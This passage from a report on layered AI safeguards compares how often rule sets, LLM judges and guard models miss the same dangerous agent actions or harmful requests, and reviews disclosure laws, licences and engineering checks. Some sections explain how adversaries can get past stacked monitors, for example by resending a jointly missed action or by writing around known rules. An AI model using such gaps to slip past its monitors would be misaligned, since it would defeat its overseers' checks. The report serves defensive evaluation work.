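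One check was a set of 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The other four were judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Three were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave the answer away.

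Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, so Opus missed about half of what Haiku missed. On its own, the rule layer did slightly worse than either judge, but its misses hardly overlapped with Opus's.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | φ | Equivalent layers |
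|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 | 2.06 |

The last column is Yang's own measure. It converts a stack's joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g*, together they miss *g* multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that equal to the joint miss rate *P* and solving for *n* gives

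*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, √(*p*₁*p*₂)). For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and *P* is 0.052, so *n* is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. For the rules and Opus, *g* is 0.119 and *P* is 0.0125, so *n* is −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06. A team that pays for two judges is getting the protection of about one and a third.

*n* is lowest when the worse layer also misses everything the better layer misses. This minimum is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rules and Opus. It rises when the layers' miss rates are very different, so a high *n* for such a pair may be weak evidence that the layers don't fail together.

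The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules plus any one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. The likely reason is the one Littlewood and Miller gave. A rule that looks for certain text will match it however innocent the surrounding request sounds, and a judge can recognise a dangerous command that nobody wrote a rule for. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients from faults in its software in much the same way.

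There were only seven joint misses, so the true figure for the rules and Opus could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.5. Yang also formally tested whether the rules and the judges fail independently, but the data weren't good enough to establish that they do.

Two of the three sets of examples also favoured the rules, which come from AgentTrust, a system Yang built. Its team had tuned the rules on one set and patched them after mistakes on the other, and they missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in those two sets. The third set covered cloud services, which the rules weren't written for, and there they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (53%). Even if a layer like that fails independently of its partner, it lets through about half of what its partner misses.

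Yang also tested the layers on risky code snippets collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and when rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. So a firm with unusual traffic shouldn't expect adding rules to give it the protection of two independent layers. All of Yang's judges were general-purpose chat models, so it's also unclear how far the results for judges apply to guard models.

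### Why accuracy alone was a poor guide

Yang's results suggest that choosing the second layer with the lowest miss rate, as a firm naturally would, can go badly wrong. For each trio of judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed and how many of those a further layer would catch. Across the four trios, the rule layer caught 86 in total and a fourth judge caught 22. Yet their miss rates when used alone were almost the same, at 13.9% for the rules and an average of 13.3% for the judges.

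Making one layer more accurate didn't necessarily improve the whole stack either. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but none of the trios caught more dangerous actions, because the judges were already catching everything the new rules caught. This result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other packs may do better. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but caught nine that the trios had missed.

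The rail company's guards show how this can happen. A specialist guard could catch 90% of harmful messages in the languages of the 300 requests and none in other languages. It would miss 73% of harmful messages overall and look almost worthless on its model card. But when added to the original guard, it would leave 70 + 15, or 85, requests uncaught, compared with 82 for the general-purpose guard that misses only 22% of harmful messages.

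### Who counts as having caught it?

The judges and rules could also return "review", which leaves the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer. The table counts reviews as catches, and on that basis GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was easily the best judge. If reviews count as misses, its miss rate rises to an unremarkable 9.8%.

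This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in all five GPT-5.5 looked better when reviews counted as catches. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to add 21 catches to those of the three Anthropic judges, but eight of the 21 were requests for review. Its errors also seemed more independent than the others' errors, but most of that advantage disappeared when reviews didn't count as catches. The two pairs in the table hardly changed, at 1.32 and 2.09 layers.

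Either way of counting can be right. A review is as effective as a block if the rail company's staff check every escalated refund before the money leaves, but not if escalations go to an inbox that someone opens only on Mondays. The supplier can't know which applies, so it should publish both figures, and an integrator who sees only one should ask how the supplier counted.

Yang's test requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had responded. The switches were concentrated in the cloud examples, where the older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions, compared with 32% in the set used to tune the rules.

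Before collecting the data, Yang had planned to keep only the batches from whichever version answered most often. That would have discarded half of the dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported the two versions separately. The rules' errors were nearly independent of both versions' errors. An integrator who tests a guard through a gateway without recording which model replies could measure one model and deploy another.

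Model versions can differ a great deal. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions and raised 76 false alarms on harmless ones, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and raised four. Yang also changed the way the tasks were delivered, so not all of this difference is due to the version. The overlap between layers was much more stable. With reviews counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers in the repeat, and the rules combined with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

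The most serious limitation is that nobody was trying to beat these safeguards. The joint miss rate of 1.3% is an average over a fixed list of actions. An attacker who finds one of the seven actions that both the rules and Opus miss can send it repeatedly, which makes the joint miss rate 100% for that attacker. An attacker who has read the rules can also avoid triggering any of them, so only the judge could catch the action. Yang's figures are a reasonable guide to accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but a firm can't use them to estimate its protection against a determined attacker.

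### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied safeguards under a simulated adversary that adapted to each one. They put seven around a chat model and repeated the experiment on a second model. The seven were:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity
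- a filter for text that the chat model finds improbable
- a simple statistic for odd-looking text, which uses no model
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the results

For each safeguard, they recorded which of 100 harmful requests the adversary could get answered, then calculated φ for every pair of safeguards. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a lot of shared weakness.

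But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the adversary three times against the chat model with no safeguards. The results of those runs correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that level. Five pairs were above it, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates in that average differed from each other by up to 0.094.

The safeguards do fail together, but the experiment can't show that any particular combination is responsible. Much of the overlap arises because some requests are easy to get answered whichever safeguards are in place, as Eckhardt and Lee would have predicted. When the researchers controlled for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average φ fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On the second model it fell by only 34%, but the adversary succeeded so rarely there that comparisons between pairs were unreliable.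 Yang had similar trouble explaining why judges fail together. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on the measure used and whether reviews counted as catches.

The adversary wrote different prompts for each safeguard, so these figures don't show whether two safeguards miss the same message. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran 800 of the prompts past all seven safeguards. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. That value would normally mean that two safeguards have identical blind spots, so anyone who measures φ should first check that both safeguards block some prompts.

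They also attacked the safeguards in combination, which is the situation a deployer faces. Without the guard model, 57% of attempts got past the other six. The expected figure, based on separate tests of the six, was 47%, and the best of them alone let through 65%. Adding five more layers to the best one therefore achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Each of the four two-layer combinations they tried let through at least as much as its better layer did alone.

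All seven safeguards together let through 2% of attacks, but the guard model alone let through 3%, so the data can't show whether the other six helped. The guard model's performance also depended on the adversary, since it let through 19% of attacks from a different kind.

The stack also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change what the chat model reads, which can affect both its answer and the later layers. The formula for combined false alarms assumes that each layer receives the same message as in testing, which wasn't true here.

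These results come from small chat models released in 2023, so the percentages won't apply to current products. They neither support nor contradict Yang's finding about rules, because the only safeguard that used no model, the statistic for odd-looking text, blocked almost nothing.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

In Yang's data, buying the second guard from another company added little independence. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no connection to Anthropic or OpenAI, and tested it on 431 of the dangerous actions. A pair made of this judge and any of the other four was worth 1.26 to 1.43 layers, about the same as two judges from one company, while pairing it with the rules was worth more than 1.8.

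Other research also suggests that stacked safeguards can fail together. Yang cites work by Elliot Kim and colleagues, who found that when models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer in most cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a study by Shashwat Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, a firm that upgrades both of its guards could lower each one's miss rate but get less benefit from having two.

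Ghanem also reports that two groups repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents instead of the students, and that the agents' programs often failed together too. In another study Ghanem cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistakes.

The probable cause is that companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem argues that safety standards accept a separate organisation as evidence of independent judgement, and that this evidence is unreliable when both organisations build on the same material. One test is whether a checker misses a larger share of a particular model's flaws than of flaws from other sources. The software firm could run this test if its chatbot and its guard came from the same lab. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured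 the whole effect across models that write, defend and attack software.

Guard models can be even more closely related. Two guards sold by different companies under different names could both descend from the same Llama model. The firm might not be able to find out, because most models on Hugging Face have no card that names their actual parent.

### What two model cards can't tell an integrator

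A model card describes one component. None of the suppliers' figures quoted in earlier sections is a joint miss rate, and Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that researchers also normally evaluate safeguards one at a time. The suppliers aren't really at fault, since they don't know what else the integrator will install.

An integrator can't work out the joint miss rate from the cards either. It can't be higher than the better layer's own miss rate, and it may be zero if the layers miss nothing in common. So for two guards that each miss 10.5%, the joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 10.5%. Cards for Yang's pair of judges and for the pair of Opus and the rules would have looked much the same, but one pair let through four times as much as the other.

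The written limits can be more useful here than the miss rates. If both cards are marked "English only", a developer can see that the second guard is unlikely to help with Polish and look for one that will. Losing a limit therefore also does more damage in a stack. Suppose the gateway's pages for the two similar guards list a miss rate of 10% and leave out the line about languages. The firm would multiply the two rates and expect 10 of the 1,000 harmful requests to get past both guards, but 82 would. The second guard does reduce the harm, but the firm's estimate is wrong by a factor of about eight, compared with about two for a single guard.

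To measure how often both guards miss the same message, the firm has to run them on the same harmful messages and count the ones that get past both. If 300 messages produced no joint misses, the firm could be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate was below 1% for messages of that kind. With these two guards and a realistic mix of languages, it would expect three joint misses but find about 25, more than 20 of them in the languages that both suppliers had warned about.

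## What could keep a limit attached to a component?

The firm with two English-only guards would have been less surprised if something had made it deal with both warnings before launch. A law, a contract, machine-readable documentation or an engineering check might do that, but they place very different demands on an integrator. A disclosure law mostly obliges suppliers to hand over information, which the integrator can then ignore, whereas a check inside the product works even if its current developers have never opened the model card.

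### What EU law makes suppliers disclose

The main European law, the AI Act of 2024, uses the term "safety component" in a way that leaves out most of the guard models and filters that protect chatbots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) revised the definition. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A filter that stops a talking teddy bear from telling a child where to find knives might qualify, but a guard that stops the rail chatbot from insulting passengers doesn't.

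The definition helps determine which systems are "high-risk" and so fall under the Act's strictest rules for products on sale. A safety component is high-risk if it goes into a product, such as a toy or a lift, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety assessment. Systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, are also high-risk, but answering questions about train tickets isn't one of those purposes.

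Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. On paper this is a strong combination, because the provider has to state the system's limits and the deployer has to respect them.

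Article 25 comes closest to addressing the problem of lost limits. Suppose a recruitment agency turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The agency becomes the provider, and under the July amendments the chatbot's original maker must cooperate with it, including by informing it of "known limitations and failure modes". But the original maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, and makers could include that sentence in the terms of every product.

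Another paragraph of Article 25 requires component suppliers and the maker of the high-risk system to agree in writing what information the maker needs. Suppliers that offer a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption could cover Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, two of the best-known guard models, because both are released under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence.

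None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but the amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

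Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose AI model to give companies that build on it a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The requirement has applied since August 2025, but makers of models already on the market by then, such as Llama Guard 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Annex XII lists the minimum information they must provide, including the model's intended tasks, size, input formats, licence and training data. The list doesn't include test results or known failures, so a maker could provide every item without giving a miss rate.

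Article 53 may not cover guard models, because it applies to general-purpose models, which must be able to do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a speech-transcription model as an example of one that is too narrow. A guard model that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" seems even narrower.

Even if a guard did count, its maker could be exempt. Chae and colleagues explain that Article 53's duty to inform downstream companies doesn't apply to free and open-source models below a very high threshold of training compute. To qualify, the supplier must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, which a model card can often provide. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts how people use the model doesn't qualify, so a supplier can lose the exemption by forbidding harmful uses.

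A new prohibition may do more than any of these disclosure duties to keep a filter's limits known. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not sell an image generator in the EU if it foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU gives prompt guardrails and content classifiers as examples of safeguards, and expects them to demonstrably reduce the risk. The rule doesn't require anyone to pass on a limit, but it gives the integrator a strong reason to look for one. For instance, a company that planned to check its generator's pictures with Llama Guard 4 would want to know that Meta's developer documentation excludes AI-generated images.

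Most of the disclosure duties haven't started, so nobody can yet tell whether they work. Critics already think they are too burdensome. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments only gave more time. The nearest precedent, the US requirement for model cards in clinical software, isn't encouraging either. It ends in late December 2026, and nobody has measured its effect.

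### Colorado's version

Colorado has a more direct rule, which its governor signed into law on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to tell deployers about their systems' known limitations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The full text, *Senate Bill 26-189*, adds that these include circumstances in which nobody should use the system.

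The law also requires a developer to notify deployers within a reasonable time of any update likely to affect the system's performance or limits. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also alerts each deployer directly. OpenAI warns in an online guide that thresholds may need recalibrating after an upgrade, but customers have to find the warning themselves.

But the law covers only systems that influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It explicitly excludes content moderation, so a guard model's usual work appears to fall outside it. Makers of components for covered systems do have duties, unless someone builds the component into such a system without their knowledge. This exception gives suppliers a small incentive not to ask who their customers are.

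The law also doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions and its use policy forbids that use. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar exception. Under both laws, a supplier can avoid having to disclose its product's limits by stating a restriction on how the product may be used.

A developer that ignores the rule in January probably won't face immediate consequences. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had stayed enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request to block the law. Before 2030, the state's attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of these systems are exempt and that individuals can't sue under the law.

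Businesses object to the timetable. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written by Crenshaw (2026) for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. In October the rules were still a draft, and the state had published no estimate of what they would cost. The complaint seems fair for the rules as a whole, but writing down limits that a developer already knows about can't be the expensive part.

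At least the duty to inform falls on the supplier. In the game that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied, the only rules that could backfire were those that applied to the last firm alone.

### Can a licence carry a warning?

A contract can put obligations on the integrator itself. Under Meta's Llama 4 licence, which covers Llama Guard 4, anyone who passes the model on or builds it into a product must supply a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". They don't have to pass on the model card, so customers may not see the miss rates it reports.

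Permissive licences carry even less. Most of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined use licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute a work. Apache 2.0 lists all its conditions for redistribution, and obeying a use policy isn't one of them. A supplier that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a use policy on its website is trying to restrict uses that the licence already permits.

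The policy may not bind anyone in any case. US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. Open-source licences are mainly copyright licences, and there is some doubt about whether copyright protects model weights. A supplier whose model is on thousands of other people's computers also can't see what they do with it.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that attaches the use policy and puts the model card in place of the copyright notice. The existing licence requires people who redistribute a work to keep its notices, so they would presumably have to keep the card too. This wouldn't necessarily help customers of a gateway, who send messages to a model on someone else's computers and never receive a copy.

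A licence is also an awkward place for most limitations, because it sets rules and most limitations are just information. A supplier could turn "tested only in English" into a rule by forbidding use in other languages, but that would shut out French and German users, for whom Granite Guardian seems to work quite well.

Contracts have some force when the supplier runs the model itself, because the supplier can cut off a customer's access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had found the problem.

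The rail company may have the most useful leverage because it is the customer. Its contract could require the software firm to name every guard model and version in the chatbot, list the languages and conditions in which each supplier tested its model, and report any change within 30 days. Someone at the firm would have to read the card to sign such a contract honestly. Adding these terms would take a few hours of a lawyer's time and probably raise the price slightly.

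The firm can still sign without reading anything. A clause that makes the firm pay if what it signed turns out to be false would help, though some firms will try to pass that cost on to their suppliers. Colorado's new law limits one way of doing so by voiding contract terms that protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Limits that software can read

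The two main formats for software bills of materials have fields for an AI model's limitations. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has had an optional text field called "limitation" since version 3.0 in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, has had a list called "technicalLimitations" since version 1.5 in 2023. CycloneDX can also hold a separate performance figure for each slice of the test data, so a supplier could enter a guard's miss rate for Hindi next to its rate for English.

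An integrator doesn't have to act on these fields, but it could set its build system to reject any model whose limitation field is empty, and to block a release when the text has changed until somebody approves the new text. A developer who closed the tab after copying the code sample would then still see the warning.

Comparing the limit with the product is harder. A person can understand "English only", but a program needs a standard format, such as language codes, to compare it with the rail company's list of languages. Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has a dedicated field for the languages a model supports.

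Uptake looks poor so far. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's tool could fill in a limitations field for only about one model in six. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies exchange these files with the field completed, or checked whether anyone acts on it. The files take little work to produce if a good model card exists. If one doesn't, a compulsory field mostly encourages filler such as "may produce harmful content", which would pass any check for an empty field.

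The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose asks for specific results to prevent filler. It has separate entries for how a model responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrased ones, role-play and long conversations, and part of a sample answer reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests". Suppliers also list known failures and untested areas. They can tick a box to show that nobody has systematically tested the model's safety across languages, which is what the rail company needed to know.

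Its most unusual section, on reuse, says that the results apply to a single release. The maker of any fine-tuned or redistributed version must update or replace the card with new evaluations, and should indicate which parts of the old card are still valid. If the software firm retrained its guard and sold the chatbot to a bus operator, it couldn't simply leave Meta's miss rates in place.

This makes sense for fine-tunes, since retraining can change every error rate. It suits compressed copies less well, because they keep nearly all of the original's limits and their makers are often hobbyists who won't run new tests. Under the guidelines, makers of derivative models also should not copy the old card word for word. But pasting the whole card preserved Llama Guard's limits, so it would be safer to require the old card in full, with the new results above it.

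The template would also need some changes for guard models. Much of it concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a guard's maker needs to report miss rates and false alarm rates.

Chae and colleagues haven't tested whether developers behave differently when they get a safety card. They acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to help consumers, and argue that developers are more sophisticated readers. That may be true, but the developers who used Python's insecure modules despite the pink warning box were sophisticated too. The card also has well over a hundred boxes and blanks, even though its designers warn against overwhelming people with too many items.

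Without a law or a licence behind it, the "must" in the template is only a request. Hosting platforms could give it some force. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms make people acknowledge safety information when they download a model, and that future software carry information about a model's origins through each modification. Hugging Face could start more simply by showing a declared parent model's limits on the new model's page until the new model's developer replaces them with test results. This would not help with the many models whose developers never declare a parent.

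### Conditions that someone has to check off

The rules are stricter for emergency shutdown systems in factories. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for these systems, a supplier that claims its component complies must provide a safety manual. The manual must describe how the component can fail and the conditions under which the safety claim holds. To rely on the claim, an integrator must meet those conditions.

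The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, also covers parts whose makers don't yet know which car they will go into. Each of these is a "safety element out of context". For a computer chip, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The chipmaker writes down its assumptions about the car, for example that a separate circuit will monitor the chip's power supply.
2. It designs and tests the chip on that basis.
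3. The carmaker compares each assumption with the actual car.
4. If an assumption is false, the carmaker changes the car or gets the chip changed, and records how it resolved the mismatch.

Like the chip's supplier, a guard model's supplier does not know whether its product will protect a ticket chatbot or a teddy bear. An integrator could treat the limits of guard products the same way as the chip's, including limits that come from the software around them. The examples below come from several products.

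| Limit or condition | What the integrator would show before launch |
|---|---|
| IBM requires Granite Guardian's yes/no mode and template | The exact text that the product sends to the guard |
| Microsoft's 2024 documentation allowed 10,000 characters per call to Prompt Shields | A test in which a longer message doesn't slip through unchecked |
| Llama Guard supports eight languages | A count of the languages that users write in, and a plan for the others |
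| On one Cloudflare interface, Guardrails logs harmful streamed replies but doesn't block them | Streaming switched off, or a second check on replies |

Good evidence of how many accidents this prevents is hard to find, because companies that follow the standards differ from others in many ways. The third step should at least catch mistakes like the lost assumption about Ariane 5's speed.

The checks in the table might take a few days for a chatbot. They take far longer for certified industrial equipment, where an assessor wants proof of everything.

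Guard models are not nearly reliable enough for that kind of certification. IEC 61508's lowest level allows a safeguard that rarely has to act to fail at most one time in ten when needed. Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of harmful replies in Meta's own English tests. An integrator can still use the checklist without getting the certificate. The bigger obstacle is probably that nobody asks the maker of a ticket chatbot for the paperwork, whereas a factory's customers and regulators do ask for it.

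### A guard that can answer "not assessed"

A check at run time enforces a condition on every message. For the rail chatbot, the software firm could put a small program, or wrapper, around the guard model. It would work like this:

1. The guard judges the message. If the answer is "unsafe", the wrapper blocks the message, whatever its language.
2. If the answer is "safe", a language detector identifies the language.
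3. If the guard supports that language, the wrapper returns "safe".
4. If it doesn't, or if the detector is unsure, the wrapper returns "not assessed".

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, the guard calls 220 of the 1,000 harmful ones "safe". Of those 220, 150 are in unsupported languages, where the guard misses half of the harmful requests. Suppose 30% of all requests are in those languages, and the wrapper uses a detector that mistakes 2% of unsupported-language messages for supported ones and 1% of supported-language messages for unsupported ones. The wrapper still blocks 780 harmful requests. Of the other 220, it returns "safe" for 72 and "not assessed" for 148.

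If the chatbot's code treats "not assessed" as permission to continue, those 148 still reach the chatbot, and all 220 get through as before. A simpler wrapper might detect the language first and never pass unsupported messages to the guard, which would otherwise catch half of the harmful ones. If the code then let everything unassessed through, 373 harmful requests would reach the chatbot instead of 220, so adding an accurate label would have made the product worse.

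Assuming the guard's false alarm rate is 1% in every language, the wrapper would also return about 298,000 messages as "not assessed", and only one in 2,000 of them would be harmful. The rail company can't pay people to read them all, but it could send them to a second guard that specialises in the missing languages. If that guard catches 90% of the 148 harmful ones, about 87 harmful requests get through in total. Running both guards on all the traffic would let 85 through, so the company gets nearly the same protection by using the second guard on less than a third of its messages. A cheaper option is to let the chatbot answer questions after an unassessed message but not issue refunds.

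Every later program also has to handle the third answer, "not assessed". Code that checks only for the word "unsafe", as the any-guardrail library does, would treat it as "safe", and the firm would again miss the limit. Still, a warning in the verdict is much harder to miss than one in a separate field, where OpenAI's moderation service puts it.

Weng, Wang and colleagues' fixes to AI agents and Python's switch to checking certificates by default provide reasonable evidence that checks of this kind work. The wrapper takes little compute because language detectors are small and fast, but short messages, mixed languages and Telugu written in another script will confuse them.

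But language is an unusually easy limit to check. No simple detector can tell whether a message depends on news from after the guard's training or belongs to a kind of attack the guard's maker never considered. The language check also required someone to state the supported languages and someone at the firm to copy the list into the wrapper, so a run-time check preserves a limit only after that limit has reached an integrator who used it.

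### Re-testing and looking after the guard

The list in the wrapper goes out of date when the supplier updates the guard. The firm therefore needs its own set of test messages to rerun after every update. It should also record which version of the model answered, because a gateway can serve a different version from the one requested.

Using the same messages each time makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the old version misses 30 of 300 harmful messages and the new one misses 45. If the firm tested each version on a different set of messages, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this big about 6% of the time. If it tested both on the same set, it can look at the messages on which they disagree. Suppose the new version misses 20 that the old one caught and catches five that the old one missed. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about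 0.4% of the time.

A firm may also find that its guard works as the supplier intended but enforces the wrong policy. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, adapted three guards to a deployer's written policy without retraining them. They trained probes on each guard's internal activity to estimate whether its verdict conflicted with the policy. They used one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The system reversed any verdict that the probe rated more likely wrong than right.

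Agreement with the policy rose for all three guards, including Llama Guard 3, on both datasets. The biggest improvement was for a guard called Beaver, from 78.7% to 92.0%. Depending on the guard and dataset, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the guard had let through. It also blocked fewer harmless items in three of the six guard and dataset combinations, but in the worst case it blocked 7 percentage points more of them.

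In one test, Sandoval and Topcu counted an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply itself contained nothing harmful. On one dataset, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, which hadn't been trained on that rule, were about 12 points worse at applying it than at applying familiar rules. The probes reduced that gap to 1.8 points. In effect, the deployer had removed a limitation instead of just passing it on.

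The method needs many examples labelled according to the deployer's policy. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to label theirs, and its labels matched human labels about 92% to 93% of the time, so some of the probes' training examples were probably mislabelled. Both datasets were in English. The rail company would need its own examples in Polish, and nobody has shown that the guard's internal activity contains enough information to classify them.

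The same probes can detect that traffic has changed, without anyone labelling new messages. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by adding, one at a time, ten kinds of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, and in 79 of them the researchers could restore performance by labelling a limited number of messages, without retraining the guard. But at the first alarm, the new material typically made up 11.5% of the traffic. For the rail chatbot, that would be 115,000 messages in a million, so a few hundred threats in Polish would be unlikely to trigger an alarm.

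The probes also need access to the guard's internal activity, which a firm has only if it runs the guard itself. The rail company's software firm uses its guard through a gateway and sees only the verdict, so for now it would have to rely on its own test messages.
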